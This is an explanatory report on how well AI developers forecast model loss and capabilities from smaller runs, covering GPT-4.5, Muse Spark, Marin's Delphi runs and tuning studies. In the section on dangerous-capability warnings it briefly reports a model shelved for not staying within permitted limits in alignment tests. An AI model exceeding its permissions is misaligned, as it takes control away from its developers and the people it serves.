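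In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek says it wanted to change its architecture by adding hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information from one layer of a model to the next. The technique had shown promise in improving performance, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers.

This kind of fault could go unnoticed in a small model. If every layer amplifies a signal by 5 percent, ten layers multiply it by about 1.6, but sixty layers multiply it by almost 19. DeepSeek solved this by restricting the connections mathematically so that they cannot amplify the signal they carry. A shallow model's loss would have given little warning of the problem, because a scaling law describes runs that train properly and does not predict when a larger run will stop training properly.

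### Comparing recipes at several sizes

The GSM8K result came from testing a change at one model size. To avoid relying on a single size, a developer can test each change at several sizes and check whether the benefit grows or shrinks with size. Inclusion AI's *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a standard procedure for this, which the company calls a wind tunnel.

Inclusion AI was preparing to train Ling-1T, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Ling-1T has 1 trillion parameters but uses about 51 billion per token, so it takes much less compute to train than an ordinary ("dense") model of the same size.

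For each proposed change, Inclusion AI trains five models of 500 million to 8 billion parameters. It uses formulas from earlier experiments to set the amount of text, the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments to its parameters). It then compares the resulting loss curve with that of the existing recipe. The company says the five runs together use 35 percent of the compute of its older method, which trained one medium-sized model on 400 billion tokens, and lead to more reliable conclusions.

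Inclusion AI also says that this discipline lets it predict final training loss to within 0.01. That would be an excellent result for large runs. At a loss of 2, the error would be half a percent, compared with the 4 percent that Choshen and colleagues considered typical of the best forecasts. However, the company makes the claim while describing the wind tunnel and does not specify which runs it predicted, so the claim may apply only to models of up to 8 billion parameters.

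Inclusion AI says that it extrapolated its findings by a factor of 100 to Ling-1T, but its own figures imply a larger factor. By the usual formula, counting only the parameters in use, the older method used about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, so the five wind-tunnel runs together used about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Ling-1T's general pre-training on 20 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much as the five runs.

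A developer can choose between two recipes without a very accurate forecast of either one. If both curves are 3 percent too low at the target, the better recipe still comes out ahead. The choice can be wrong if the curves cross beyond the largest small run, and small runs at five sizes give much better evidence about whether they will cross than runs at one size.

The company also used more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters to derive a formula for how much compute a mixture-of-experts model saves over a dense model of equal performance. The formula gave a saving of more than sevenfold for the design the company chose. Inclusion AI could only partly check this prediction, but says that the finished models confirmed it. For example, its smallest model uses 1.4 billion parameters at a time and did at least as well as dense models with up to 10 billion.

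This evidence is encouraging but fairly loose, since benchmark scores also depend on data and post-training. A stricter test would be to train a dense model on the same data and measure how much compute it needed to match the other model's loss.

### Muse Spark

By 2026, Meta had rebuilt its training methods and released a new model, Muse Spark. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that the model's capabilities "should scale predictably and efficiently". It supports this with results from pre-training and reinforcement learning, but includes no forecast that Meta made in advance and no comparison of predicted and actual figures.

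Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models trained with its new pre-training recipe, then compared how much compute different recipes need to reach a given level of performance. It concluded that the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute.

This kind of claim is sensitive to small errors in loss. With the worked example's numbers, a loss 4 percent above the forecast would shrink a tenfold saving to about 1.6-fold. Meta's claim would be much safer if its small models had reached Maverick's level, because it would then require no extrapolation. It is unclear from the announcement whether they did.

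Outsiders cannot calculate an extrapolation factor for Muse Spark either. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta did not disclose the model's parameter count, architecture or training data. For Llama 3, Meta had published all the figures needed for the calculation.

Meta claims "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning. Its charts show how often the model solves training problems on a single attempt and how often it solves them at least once in 16 attempts. Both rates rise roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. Accuracy also rises smoothly on a set of tasks that Meta did not use in training.

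These charts are good evidence that the training was stable, which is an achievement because reinforcement learning at this scale often isn't. But a smooth curve doesn't show that anyone predicted how steep it would be or where it would level off. To demonstrate prediction, Meta would have had to fit the first part of the curve and show how well that fit matched the rest. Reflection's claim in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the same limitation. The company says that Beam's capabilities kept improving as it used more compute on reinforcement learning, "with no sign of a plateau", but this doesn't forecast what more compute would bring.

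Meta also describes a "phase transition" during the same training, in which it penalized Muse Spark for thinking too long before answering. On some tests, including the AIME mathematics contest, the model at first improved by thinking for longer. It then abruptly began to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. Extrapolating the length of its reasoning from early in training would have wrongly predicted that it would keep rising, even though accuracy was rising smoothly overall.

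Meta plans to use Muse Spark as evidence about larger models. According to Fortune (2026), Muse Spark is the first step on a "scaling ladder" on which each generation validates the last. This approach is cautious because each extrapolation is shorter and the company can adjust after every model. Developers can also do well this way without long-range forecasts, so a series of successful models is not by itself evidence that they can make such forecasts.

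### The published forecasts compared

The table lists the forecasts and related claims from these developers, along with OpenAI's for GPT-4. Where a developer did not give an extrapolation factor, the figure comes from its compute or from parameters multiplied by tokens. "Not shown" means the developer cites no record of the forecast made before the outcome.

| Source and model | Quantity | Extrapolation factor | Registered? | Error |
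|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Loss on internal code | At least 10,000 | Made shortly after the run started, but no public record | "High accuracy", no figure |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Mean log pass rate on HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 | Yes, internally, before training ended | Very accurate on one group, too optimistic on the easiest, no figures |
| Yang and colleagues, Baichuan 2 7B and 13B | Final loss | About 6 and 11 | Not shown | "High accuracy", no figure |
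| *MAP-Neo*, 7.8B | Training loss | About 24 | Not shown | "Close to" the prediction |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 405B | Score on ARC Challenge | 3,800 for the probability of correct answers, about 50 for its conversion to a score | Not shown | Slightly too low, no figure |
| *Every Activation Boosted*, Ling 2.0 | Final training loss | Unclear | Not shown | Within 0.01, runs not specified |
| *MiniLingua*, 1B | Training loss | Unclear | Not shown | "Consistent", no figure |
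| Meta, Muse Spark | Compute needed to match an older model | Unknown | No forecast given | None given |

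## What developers said about coming models, and how it turned out

Developers have published no forecast for most of the largest training runs since GPT-4. For those runs, the evidence is what executives and researchers said in public and what employees told journalists. This is weaker evidence than a published forecast because the speakers rarely give a number or explain what they measured. Executives also want to sound confident in front of investors, and employees who talk to the press may be unhappier than their colleagues.

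### Two executives on what they could predict

In March 2023, OpenAI announced its plan to register forecasts of its models' abilities. In a Financial Times interview that November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said predicting GPT-5's abilities was a "guessing game" until OpenAI had trained the model. He added that OpenAI was trying to get better at it because such predictions matter for safety.

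Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2023 that loss is very predictable, but that it is hard to tell when a particular ability such as arithmetic or programming will appear. He compared this to the weather, where averages are much easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

These remarks are fairly credible because neither man gained anything by admitting ignorance. By November 2024, Amodei was also hedging about the scaling laws themselves. He called them "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe, and said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain. Bloomberg quoted him in an article that NDTV reprinted as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*.

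### OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5

A few hours before OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, made the clearest claim of a successful forecast. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that OpenAI makes projections "based on all the models we've trained before" and that GPT-4.5 was the point at the next order of magnitude. Asked whether returns were tailing off, he said OpenAI was "seeing the same returns".

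Chen presumably meant the same return for each tenfold increase in compute. Adding the same amount of compute each time would bring smaller and smaller gains. Even with tenfold increases, each one lowers loss by a smaller absolute amount than the one before, as in the worked example. "The same returns" and "diminishing returns" may therefore describe the same curve.

Chen also used the model's name as evidence. He said OpenAI can predict how much a model will improve from an order of magnitude of compute and efficiency gains, and that this model "aligns with what 4.5 would be". By OpenAI's informal convention, a whole version number means about 100 times more compute, so half a number means about 10 times more. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reaches the same factor by guessing that the model had 5 times GPT-4's parameters and twice its training data.

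However, OpenAI chose the name after it had seen the model. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said that OpenAI originally intended the model to be GPT-5, but that it never improved enough across the board to justify that name. If they are right, the model could have missed OpenAI's original target and still matched its new name. The name is good evidence for Chen's claim only if OpenAI chose it before training.

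Chen did not give a predicted value, a measured value or a date. He spoke of "performance", which could mean loss, benchmark scores or both. If he meant loss, the extrapolation from GPT-4 was much easier than the one OpenAI reported for GPT-4 itself, because it covered a factor of 10 in compute rather than 10,000.

#### What the training team said

In April 2025, OpenAI released a recorded conversation between Altman and three people who worked on the model. One of them said that test loss is predictable, and that lower loss turns into greater intelligence in "mysterious" ways. Amodei had said something similar in 2023. OpenAI had since trained a much larger model and still couldn't explain the connection.

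According to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made notes on the recording, the team started planning about a year before the training run and did several large trial runs to reduce the risk. It also studied how each proposed improvement behaved at different scales, to make sure the benefit would last. One speaker was nonetheless surprised by how differently parts of the work scaled. Another said the finished model had nuanced abilities that no one had expected.

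A team can accurately predict the combined effect of several improvements even if it is wrong about each one. Suppose it expects ten improvements to save 10 percent of compute each, but five save 5 percent and five save 15 percent. The combined saving is almost exactly what the team expected. The score on a benchmark that depends heavily on one of the ten could still be well above or below the forecast.

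The team also changed the run while it was under way, and some of the changes helped more than it had expected. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops, diagnoses and restarts its large runs, and that it did so with GPT-4. This makes the forecast harder to score. If engineers only fix bugs they found by comparing the loss with the predicted curve, the forecast worked as intended. But if they keep adding improvements until the loss reaches the curve, the final match is partly a result of their persistence. Outsiders cannot tell from Chen's remarks which of these happened.

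### What employees said about Orion

The press had been writing about the same model for months under its internal name, Orion. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly. According to passages quoted in the Obsolete Newsletter's *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*, Altman had told staff in May 2024 that Orion would likely be significantly better than the last flagship model, released a year earlier. Employees who later used or tested Orion found that it improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee said it was better at language tasks but might not be better at coding.

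Bloomberg published a similar account a few days later. According to two people familiar with the matter, Orion "did not hit the company's desired performance" and was not as big an improvement over GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. They said it did badly on coding questions it had not been trained on, partly because OpenAI lacked enough coding data. NDTV's copy of the article dates this weakness to late summer, but the first round of training ended in September, so the sources may have been describing an unfinished model. TechCentral's later copy omits the date, which makes the weakness seem to apply to the trained model.

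In December, people close to the project told Seetharaman (2024), for the Wall Street Journal's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, and that each had run into new problems and fallen short of what researchers hoped for. According to the excerpts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, the computing for each run cost around half a billion dollars, and executives would decide whether to call a model GPT-5 largely on gut feeling. That is hard to reconcile with Chen's account of a naming rule based on predicted returns.

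If OpenAI needed more than one attempt, Chen's claim applies only to the attempt that worked. A forecast that holds for a successful run is still useful, but a developer deciding whether to spend half a billion dollars also wants to know how likely the run is to succeed, which a scaling law does not predict.

The three articles rely on anonymous sources, who may overlap, so they don't count as three independent confirmations, but their main point is the same. OpenAI declined to comment on Bloomberg's article.

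#### Orion after a fifth of its training

Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) reported that OpenAI employees found Orion had reached GPT-4's level after only 20 percent of its training. Dataconomy concluded that the remaining 80 percent was unlikely to bring significant advances, reasoning that models improve most at the start of training.

The Chinchilla formula, which adds separate penalties to the loss for limited model size and limited data, gives a different result. Suppose that GPT-4 had the best balance of size and data for its compute, that Orion had 5 times the parameters and twice the data, and that both followed the formula with exponents of 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. After a fifth of its training, Orion would have seen 40 percent as much text as GPT-4 saw in total. Its size penalty would be 57 percent of GPT-4's, and its data penalty 140 percent.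 GPT-4's two penalties would be nearly equal, so these differences would almost cancel out, and Orion would match GPT-4's loss about 18 percent of the way through training.

So the reported 20 percent is roughly what a scaling law would predict for a run that was going well. The rest of the training would remove nearly a third of the reducible loss (the loss above the floor that scaling can't lower). This calculation depends on guesses about both models, and the employees were presumably judging answers rather than loss. But it shows that Dataconomy was wrong to treat the early match with GPT-4 as a sign of trouble.

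### Whether both accounts can be true

Chen said GPT-4.5 matched OpenAI's projections, and employees said it disappointed them. Both statements can be true if Chen and the employees were comparing the model with different things.

The employees in The Information's article compared Orion's improvement with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more compute. Orion took about 10 times more than GPT-4. If all three models lay on one curve with the Chinchilla exponent of −0.18, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would remove 56 percent of the reducible loss, and the step to Orion would remove 34 percent of what remained. The first drop would be almost four times as large as the second in absolute terms, so a model exactly on trend would disappoint anyone who expected another step as large as GPT-4's.

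Bloomberg's sources made a fairer comparison, with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which by OpenAI's convention was also about a tenfold increase. The curve still predicts a drop in loss for Orion only about two-thirds as large, so their observation doesn't contradict Chen either. The agreement is less certain, though, because the sources would have made the same complaint if the loss had been somewhat worse than forecast.

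OpenAI's scores for the finished model show how uneven the improvement was. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, its predecessor in ChatGPT, and with o3-mini, one of its small reasoning models:

| Benchmark (percent) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
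| MMMLU, questions in many languages | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance programming jobs | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table, including both coding benchmarks, so the employee who doubted its coding ability in November was too pessimistic about the version OpenAI released. OpenAI had spent months on post-training between that comment and the release. The improvements were uneven, like GPT-4's exam results, and ranged from 3.6 to 27.4 points.

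#### An outside check against the trend

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests Chen's claim using public data. It fits a trend between pre-training compute and benchmark scores for eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months. It then extrapolates the trend to GPT-4.5, whose pre-training compute it estimates at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times its estimate for GPT-4. GPT-4.5's scores fall on or above the trend.

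A simpler calculation gives the same answer for GPQA. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that scores on the hardest part of that benchmark rise by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute beyond 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 405B scored 51.1 percent with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, GPT-4.5, which had about 6.6 times more compute, would score roughly 10 points higher, or 61 percent, but it scored 71.4 percent.

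Neither calculation tests OpenAI's own forecast, because both were made after the fact and mix two companies' recipes, and OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4.5's compute. Post-training also improved between the models, and Epoch AI notes that newer models tend to beat older ones trained with the same compute. A 2025 model should therefore score above a line fitted to 2024 models, even if extra pre-training helped slightly less than expected. Still, if the returns to pre-training had collapsed, the score would probably have been well below the line.

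#### What OpenAI failed to foresee

By the time GPT-4.5 came out, developers had matched GPT-4 with models that were 4 to 8 times smaller, according to estimates in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Reasoning models had also overtaken GPT-4.5 in mathematics, with o3-mini scoring more than twice as high on AIME at a fraction of the price. Kahn reports that Altman warned at the launch that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks".

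A scaling law could not have predicted this, because it describes how one recipe improves with more compute, not whether a different recipe will soon do better. Even if OpenAI had forecast GPT-4.5's performance perfectly, the model could still have been a poor use of compute. OpenAI's later choices fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that OpenAI turned to post-training because additional compute brought better returns there. A GPT-5 that followed the old convention would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

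Changes to the training data may also have mattered if OpenAI's small runs did not include them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* cites a report that OpenAI trained Orion partly on text generated by GPT-4 and o1, and that an employee worried Orion would come to resemble those models.

People at OpenAI also misjudged how users would react, though not all in the same direction. The employees who spoke to the press found the model underwhelming. The training team, according to Deciphr AI, found that people liked it "much more than we thought". Reception at launch was mixed, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model "a nothing burger". The team's remark is weak evidence because it was also good publicity, but it suggests that even the people who watched the loss fall for months did not know how much users would value the model.

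OpenAI most plausibly predicted the loss well and then had to find out what the model could do at that loss. A serious error in the predicted loss would be harder to reconcile with the benchmark scores, but there may have been a modest one that the public evidence could not reveal.

### Large models that Anthropic and Meta held back

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus is a more direct case of a missed expectation. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the model beat its predecessor on evaluations, "but not by as much as it should", given its size and cost (the article appears in NDTV). The word "should" implies that Anthropic had some idea of how much a larger model would improve, but the source did not say whether this was a fitted curve or a hope. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company removed the model from its website as a marketing decision. Anthropic never released a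 model under that name.

The same Bloomberg article cites three people who said a coming version of Google's Gemini was not meeting internal expectations. Google DeepMind replied that it was pleased with its progress.

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. The company said the model had a mixture-of-experts design with nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them in use at a time, and published benchmark results that compared well with GPT-4.5's. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release to the autumn or later. Its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and some staff doubted that the gains over earlier versions justified releasing it.

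Meta did not give a technical explanation at the time. The research firm SemiAnalysis later blamed several choices, including restricting the model's attention to blocks of text and changing, partway through training, how it assigned tokens to experts. If that account is right, Meta changed Behemoth's training method during the run, and no curve fitted beforehand would have applied to the result. Meta had carefully forecast Llama 3's performance only a year earlier, so having a forecasting method was evidently not enough. The company then rebuilt its training methods for Muse Spark.

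Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival, told Reuters in November 2024 that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The Obsolete Newsletter points out that his new company had much less money than its competitors, so he had an interest in making this claim. Chen had an interest in claiming the opposite. The outside calculations support Chen's account of how extra compute affected GPT-4.5's scores, but the decisions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggest that such gains were often not worth the price.

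### Warnings about dangerous capabilities

Developers also make predictions when they warn that a model may become dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts abilities into levels. A model reaches the High level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice (someone with basic technical training) create a known biological threat.

In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected its coming models to reach the High level in biology. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology. The warning was correct in the sense that the classification followed, but OpenAI did not name a model or give a probability. It also issued the warning only a month before the release, when development must have been well advanced. The warning is therefore evidence that OpenAI could project the trend in its recent models, but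 it doesn't show that the company could predict abilities from small runs before training.

OpenAI also said that it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and that it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI therefore judged its own prediction, and when the evidence was unclear, it chose the classification it had predicted. Caution was probably the right policy, but it makes the outcome a poor test of the forecast.

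The warning about GPT-6 Astra came closer to a real test. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, rather than only treating the model as if it had. But Astra was already in development when OpenAI gave the warning, so the warning was more like a forecast based on early observation of the model than one made before training.

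"Cannot rule out" is also hard to score because it is compatible with either outcome. Suppose a company issues a warning whenever it sees at least a 10 percent chance that a model will cross a threshold. If the chance is exactly 10 percent each time, about nine in ten of the models it warns about will not cross the threshold, even though the company judged every case correctly. A careless company that warns about every model would look just as good after one of its models crossed the threshold. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need a stated probability, a test fixed in advance, and a record of the models the company did not warn about.

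Failing to warn is also a much worse error than warning unnecessarily, because it could leave a dangerous model without safeguards, while an unnecessary warning delays some work. A sensible company will therefore warn even when the probability of danger is fairly low, and its warnings will look inaccurate if readers take them as statements of what will probably happen.

A model can also fail in ways that its capability level doesn't describe. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do. OpenAI had planned an October release, so it presumably expected the model to pass, but a release plan is only a loose forecast, since companies schedule products knowing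 that tests may stop them. OpenAI found the problem by testing the trained model, and none of the forecasts developers have published cover this kind of behaviour.

### Whether safety rules require forecasts

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, when Anthropic tested a model, it had to forecast informally whether further training and better prompting would improve the results before the next round of tests. These forecasts covered only existing models and looked only a few months ahead. The policy relied mainly on frequent testing, with a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one tested. One trigger for a full assessment was a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). Frequent testing is a reasonable substitute for long-range forecasts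 as long as dangerous abilities do not appear suddenly between two tests.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier of systemic risk their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Such an estimate could be scored later, unlike "cannot rule out". But the code doesn't require companies to predict a particular model's abilities before training it, and they send their full safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public.

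## Experiments that test forecasts of loss

Open research projects publish their settings, data, forecasts and training logs, so outsiders can calculate a forecast's error. The best have forecast loss to within a fraction of a percent. But for about two years, results from small runs also led much of the field to misjudge how large its models should be.

### How small runs led developers to build the wrong models

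In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should increase model size much faster than data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues summarized this rule as training a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times more text when compute increases 10 times. They found instead that model size and data should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

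With 1,000 times more compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 170 times larger, trained on about 6 times more text, while Hoffmann's rule multiplies both model size and the amount of text by about 32.

Lourie and colleagues write that, as a result, early language models were trained on too little text for their size. One example is DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text.

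By a rough calculation, a model with the best balance of size and data could have reached Gopher's loss with a little under half of Gopher's compute. The calculation assumes that Chinchilla had that balance and that both models followed the Chinchilla formula, with exponents of 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. The part of Gopher's reducible loss due to limited size would then be 62 percent of Chinchilla's, and the part due to limited data 177 percent, making the total about 19 percent higher.

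Lourie and colleagues credit Porian and colleagues (2024) with tracing the disagreement to three choices of method, which mainly affect small models.

Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings, the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers, out of their parameter counts. A small model with 8 layers, lists of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 25 million parameters in its layers and another 26 million in its embeddings. A model with 80 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and the same vocabulary has 64 billion in its layers and only 0.4 billion in its embeddings. The large model is about 2,600 times larger than the small one if embeddings are excluded, but about 1,300 times larger if they are included. Excluding them can therefore exaggerate how fast model size should grow.

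The length of the warm-up also mattered. Developers usually start training with a very low learning rate and raise it over the first steps. A warm-up of 3,000 steps takes up 60 percent of a 5,000-step run, but only 3 percent of a 100,000-step run. Small models with short runs waste much of their training on the warm-up, so they seem to need more text than they do. As a result, the need for text appears to grow more slowly with model size than it actually does.

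The third cause was tuning. The best learning rate and batch size change with model size, so settings that suit the larger models in a series can worsen the smaller ones' performance and change the slope of the curve.

### Marin's registered forecasts

The open project Marin logs the settings, code versions, data and measurements of its experiments, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). In 2026 it also registered forecasts before large runs, which makes its work the best public test of loss forecasting.

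Marin's earlier way of training models made forecasting very difficult. In its retrospective on a model with 32 billion parameters, Marin describes its approach as starting a run, monitoring it closely and making "evidence-driven changes mid-flight". The team reused most of the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter model, and this mostly worked. But the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and according to Google's account there were "architectural switches and restarts". A curve fitted to small runs could not have described a model whose architecture changed partway through training, so useful forecasts required a recipe that stayed fixed during the run.

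Marin's 2026 Delphi models use such a recipe. The team fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and registered a forecast for a run of 10^23 FLOP, about 333 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The larger run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 628 billion tokens. According to Marin, the model's final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast.

This was a demanding test. If Delphi's loss fell at the rate in the Chinchilla formula, a 333-fold increase in compute would remove about 65 percent of the reducible loss, so a forecast of no improvement would have been very poor. The error was also small in terms of compute. If a fifth of the final loss was reducible, a 0.2 percent error in loss is equivalent to misjudging the run's compute by about 6 percent.

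Delphi's error was much lower than the 4 percent that Choshen and colleagues considered the best a forecaster could typically achieve. This suggests that a well-controlled recipe has much less random variation than the models they studied, although one very accurate forecast could be partly luck.

Marin also registered a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model that has 129 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. This run also used 10^23 FLOP. Its final loss was below the registered one, according to a repost of Liang's announcement in May 2026. A lower loss means a better model, but it doesn't show that the forecast was accurate. The forecast was almost exactly right if the final loss was 2.25, but almost 5 percent too high if it was 2.15.

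#### A forecast for a much larger model

Marin's next large run is a harder test. The model has about 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time. Marin's scaling law for it is based on four smaller runs. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) report archiving the law's forecasts and their own on 25 August 2026. By 24 September, the run was almost 15 percent complete and had produced 14 new measurements.

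Marin's law differed from these measurements by 0.0576 nats on average. For losses between 2 and 3, that is an error of about 2 to 3 percent, at least ten times the error reported for the largest Delphi run. The final loss could still be closer to the forecast, since these measurements cover only the early part of training.

Li and Liu's forecast missed by only 0.0216. They used TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting missing values in tables of numbers, and gave it the four smaller runs plus five measurements from the first 4 percent of the large run. When they gave it only the smaller runs, its error was 0.0788, larger than that of Marin's law. The improvement therefore came from the early measurements of the large run rather than from a better method of extrapolation.

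Similarly, updating the forecasts for seven of the larger Delphi runs after the first 20 percent of each run reduced the average error for the rest by 56 percent. A developer can use such an updated forecast to stop a disappointing run early, but not to decide whether to build the computing cluster or start the run.

### Settings that carry over to larger models

A scaling law describes the large run only if the developer trains the large model about as well as the small ones. But nobody can afford to try hundreds of learning rates at full scale. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to find the best settings for a small model and use a rule to convert them into settings for a large one.

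Some optimizers make this conversion easier. With an ordinary optimizer, parameters can grow or shrink during training, so the same adjustment may be large relative to some and tiny relative to others. Delphi uses Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix (a table of parameters) fixed, so the learning rate directly sets how much the matrix changes at each step relative to its size.

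*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tested whether Hyperball keeps the best learning rate stable as models grow. Across models with 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with about 3 for the widely used optimizer AdamW and 4 for a newer one, MuonW. With Hyperball, it also varied by a factor of only about 1.4 when the researchers widened the model sixteenfold.

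Delphi's recipe still has to correct the learning rate for the length of training. The reference rate is for 2.5 billion tokens. For the largest run, with 628 billion tokens, the correction reduces the rate to about a fifth of the reference value, before the recipe's other adjustments.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) combines a similar optimizer with a different conversion rule. A single search on small models set the learning rates for a whole series of runs. At the largest scale, about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a standard version of the Muon optimizer needed about 1.6 times as much compute as the new method to reach the same loss.

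A program can learn from past runs how optimizer settings affect a model's loss. Marin trained 3,737 models with different optimizer settings, under 24 combinations of model width, batch size and amount of text. Li and Liu hid all the results for one combination at a time and used the others to predict which settings would do best. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. The settings with the lowest predicted loss gave models whose actual loss was, on average, only 0.0038 nats higher than that of the best models Marin had found.

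These rules may not apply to other recipes. In another set of training runs, called StepLaw, Li and Liu found that the best learning rate rises with the amount of training text, whereas Delphi's rule lowers it. Both may be right, because the two sets of runs differ in their optimizers and other settings. But a developer who used either rule without checking it could train the large model badly and miss the forecast.

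When the conversion works, small and large runs are similar throughout training, not only in their final loss. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that the loss curves of models of different sizes fall onto a single curve after a simple rescaling, if the developer sets the hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) by a particular rule.

### How much tuning small models need

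The conversion rule is useful only if the developer has found good settings for the small models, which takes more work than researchers usually put in. Lourie and colleagues show why in experiments on models of 4 to 34 million parameters.

Good settings are much rarer in smaller models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The table shows the chance of finding at least one such combination, calculated from these shares, and Lourie and colleagues' result for each amount of tuning.

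| Combinations tried at each size | Chance of a good one, 4 million parameters | Chance of a good one, 134 million parameters | Scaling law found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% | None |
| 16 | 73% | Over 99% | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Over 99% | Nearly 100% | Visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Accurate |

A poor search leaves the smallest models further from their best loss than the larger ones are. This makes the curve too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic. Even 64 combinations were not enough for accurate extrapolation, because a difference of 0.1 bits per character is large compared with the errors that matter in a forecast.

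Lourie and colleagues explain the difference by the number of settings that effectively matter, γ, which falls towards one as models grow. They estimate that the error left after M random tries shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ). Trying four times as many combinations therefore halves the error if four settings matter, and divides it by 16 if only one does. It makes sense, then, to search most thoroughly with small models, which also take the least compute to train.

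Other choices were less important. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error of the forecast, and lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut it by 98 percent. But the scaling law was recognizable without these refinements. The researchers also counted parameters in six ways, with and without embeddings, and got a reasonable law each time.

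This last result is consistent with the explanation of Kaplan and Hoffmann's disagreement. Lourie and colleagues tested forecasts of loss, while the disagreement was about how best to divide compute between model size and data. Loss changes slowly near the best division, so two curves can forecast almost the same loss and still imply quite different choices of model size and data.

#### The limits of very small models

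With enough tuning, Lourie and colleagues' curves predicted loss well for models about ten times larger than those used in the fit. For even larger models, small errors in the fit grew, mainly because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely.

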